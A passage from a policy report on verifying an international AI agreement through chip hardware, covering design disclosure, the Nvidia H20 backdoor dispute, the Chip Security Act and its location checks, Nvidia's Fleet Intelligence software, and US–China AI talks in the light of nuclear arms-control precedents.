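Baker and colleagues nevertheless suggest that disclosure may be less damaging than it seems, and there are good reasons to agree. A rival that obtains a chip can already take it apart layer by layer, as commercial laboratories do. In 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights opened a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, although American export rules were supposed to prevent this. Knowing a chip's layout also isn't enough to manufacture it, and manufacturing is where Chinese companies are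 furthest behind. A design loses much of its commercial value once the maker's next generation is on sale, so the maker could wait until then to disclose it, although the other side would have to rely on unexamined chips in the meantime.

These arguments are weaker for the newest chips. Complete design files would save a competitor the work of reconstructing the circuit from images, and they would help attackers look for flaws in millions of chips already in use.

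The two sides could avoid most of this by disclosing only a small, separate device. How much of an obstacle secrecy remains depends on what the device does.

| Device | What the other side would need to see | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Power sensor | The sensor's full design, and where it connects to the server | Hardly anyone, if the two sides design it together |
| Tap between servers | The tap's full design, and the layout of the network | The Prover, which would have to show inspectors its network |
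| Tap between individual AI chips | The same, plus details of the chips' proprietary links | The maker of the AI chip |
| Trusted cluster that re-runs training | The design and firmware of the AI chips inside it | The chip's maker, its foundry and the firms that license blocks to it |
| Security features in the AI chip | The same, for every type of chip in use | The same companies |

For the last row, Baker and colleagues propose that the maker disclose the chip's security circuits and keep the rest secret. One research task they list is to develop open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, which makers could then build into leading AI chips. But keeping the rest secret leaves room for the decoy problem, in which the inspected circuits match their design but don't control the chip.

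### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In 2025 China and the American chip maker Nvidia argued publicly about alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with American export rules. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged backdoors. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely disabling chips was mature.

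Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware and never should, because hackers could exploit such a feature and the owner couldn't remove it. He cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while giving the authorities a way to listen in. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Later in August a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster claimed that the H20 could contain a remote shutdown function, and news organizations reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

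Neither side published evidence that could settle the matter. The regulator released no test results, chip images or suspicious code, and did not name the experts. Nvidia released neither the full design nor an independent teardown. A maker's denial is weak evidence, since a company that had planted a backdoor would deny it too. But there was even less evidence for the accusation, and it came from a government that wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Chinese laboratories could have opened as many H20s as they liked, so the lack of published findings is some evidence against the claim, though a Trojan in such an advanced chip would be very hard to find without the layout.

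Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China, in some cases inside the servers themselves. The report gives Chinese buyers a reason to open their servers, but it doesn't support the claim about the H20, because it describes trackers added to particular shipments after the chips were made.

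### The Chip Security Act

The regulator was probably referring to proposals such as the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress had introduced in May 2025. The bill is meant to stop smuggling rather than verify a treaty, but it is the closest the United States has come to requiring verification features for AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

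As of early December 2026, the act was not yet law. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland reports that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it in the final bill, and that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, as they have passed one every year for half a century.

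The version that one of its sponsors offered as an amendment in June gives the Commerce Department a year to require some way of verifying whether exported AI chips have reached a forbidden destination. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists several that would qualify:

- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
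- messages between the chip and a server in a known place, which show roughly where the chip is

The messages can show how far away a chip could be because no signal travels faster than light. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the message and the reply have covered at most 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler could delay the answer but couldn't speed it up. The method depends on a secret key, because someone who copied the key out of the chip could send the answer from another place.

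Supporters say the Chip Security Act would let companies export more chips with less risk. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that exporters need confidence that their chips won't reach the Chinese military (the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). According to an earlier draft published by the House Rules Committee, better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export rules and larger shipments to partner countries. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the direct cost to the government at a small amount, about $12 million through 2031.

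The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The feasibility objection now looks weaker, because Nvidia said on November 30 that it would require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that cost is still an issue for Nvidia.

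A more serious objection for verification is that the law could make foreign buyers trust American chips less. Huizenga's text tries to limit this by specifying that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch (a feature that disables a chip outside an approved area) or physical changes to the hardware for checking location. But the wording doesn't forbid such features, and the department could require stronger mechanisms later. Foster also plans a bill requiring each advanced chip to verify a license before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That would be fairly close to the remote control that Chinese regulators had alleged.

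The text would require the Commerce Department to estimate what it would cost to tamper with chips or get around the mechanisms on a large scale, and to examine whether the mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. This would be useful for any future agreement, because designers of tamper-proof enclosures currently lack public estimates of the cost per chip.

Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, is an example of partial disclosure. An open-source program on the customer's server collects data about the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. The program can only read data, and on the newest chips it can also use attestation to confirm that they are genuine (TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026)). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the new requirement to use the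 software applies to neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power, outside the United States. A customer can read the program's code to see what it sends. But the chip itself is closed and the data goes to an American company, so this would probably satisfy a commercial customer in Malaysia more easily than the Chinese government.

### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, and the US government calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control,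 and setting up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

The aims Bessent listed did not include verification equipment, and no reported outcome of the talks involves any. The main result he announced was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks includes that understanding (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so it has no terms that a device could check. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

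Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a system for reporting incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that current relations allow. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

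A reporting channel could still become useful for verification. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange notifications, and the centers soon carried inspection notices under the missile treaty signed later that year. Baker similarly found that every one of the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control followed a weaker one. But the Soviet and American governments were already negotiating the treaty when they created the centers, and China and the United States have announced no comparable negotiations on AI.

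### Two readings of the record

Past arrangements may show that rivals can agree on small devices built for a single purpose. Russia accepted American uranium monitors for 14 years, and two missile treaties included neutron detectors. Britain and Norway designed an information barrier together, though they are allies. Even Huawei, which had commercial secrets to protect, opened its source code to a British evaluation centre. All of these arrangements limited what the inspecting side could learn, and most gave the host something it wanted in return.

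On this reading, the H20 is a poor comparison for a power sensor. It was a very complex chip designed by one American company, and no agreement gave Chinese engineers the right to see its layout. A power sensor could have a published design, contain no radio, and go to a laboratory of the Prover's choice before installation. If Chinese officials suspected a backdoor, they could demand that both sides open more sensors instead of issuing a summons.

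The other reading is that states will reject such devices, however simple, because they distrust foreign hardware. Britain removed Huawei from its 5G networks after years of reviewing the company's code, partly because of Huawei's ties to the Chinese state. China warned its companies about the H20 without first publishing any evidence. An official who wants to refuse a device can always say that inspectors might have missed something, and no inspection can prove otherwise. American politicians would probably be just as suspicious of a Chinese sensor in an American data center. The nuclear precedents also come largely from the 1990s, when Russia needed money and relations were unusually good.

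The first reading fits the evidence on sensors better, because the failures mostly involved complex or closed equipment, or attempts to measure weapon components. It is less convincing for taps, which handle far more sensitive data than a neutron detector does. It hardly applies to trusted clusters of leading AI chips. The second reading is strongest where a government has another reason to reject foreign equipment, such as protecting its own chip industry. A jointly owned sensor that nobody sells would remove that motive.

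The United States and China have not tested any such device together, so neither reading has been checked in the case that matters most. Baker and colleagues want pilot programs, and they want independent teams to try to break the proposed devices. The two governments could start with a few dozen identical power sensors, let each side dismantle as many as it liked, and run the rest in one ordinary data center in each country. If officials refused to run the sensors even after their own engineers had found nothing wrong, that would be good evidence that more inspection wouldn't help.
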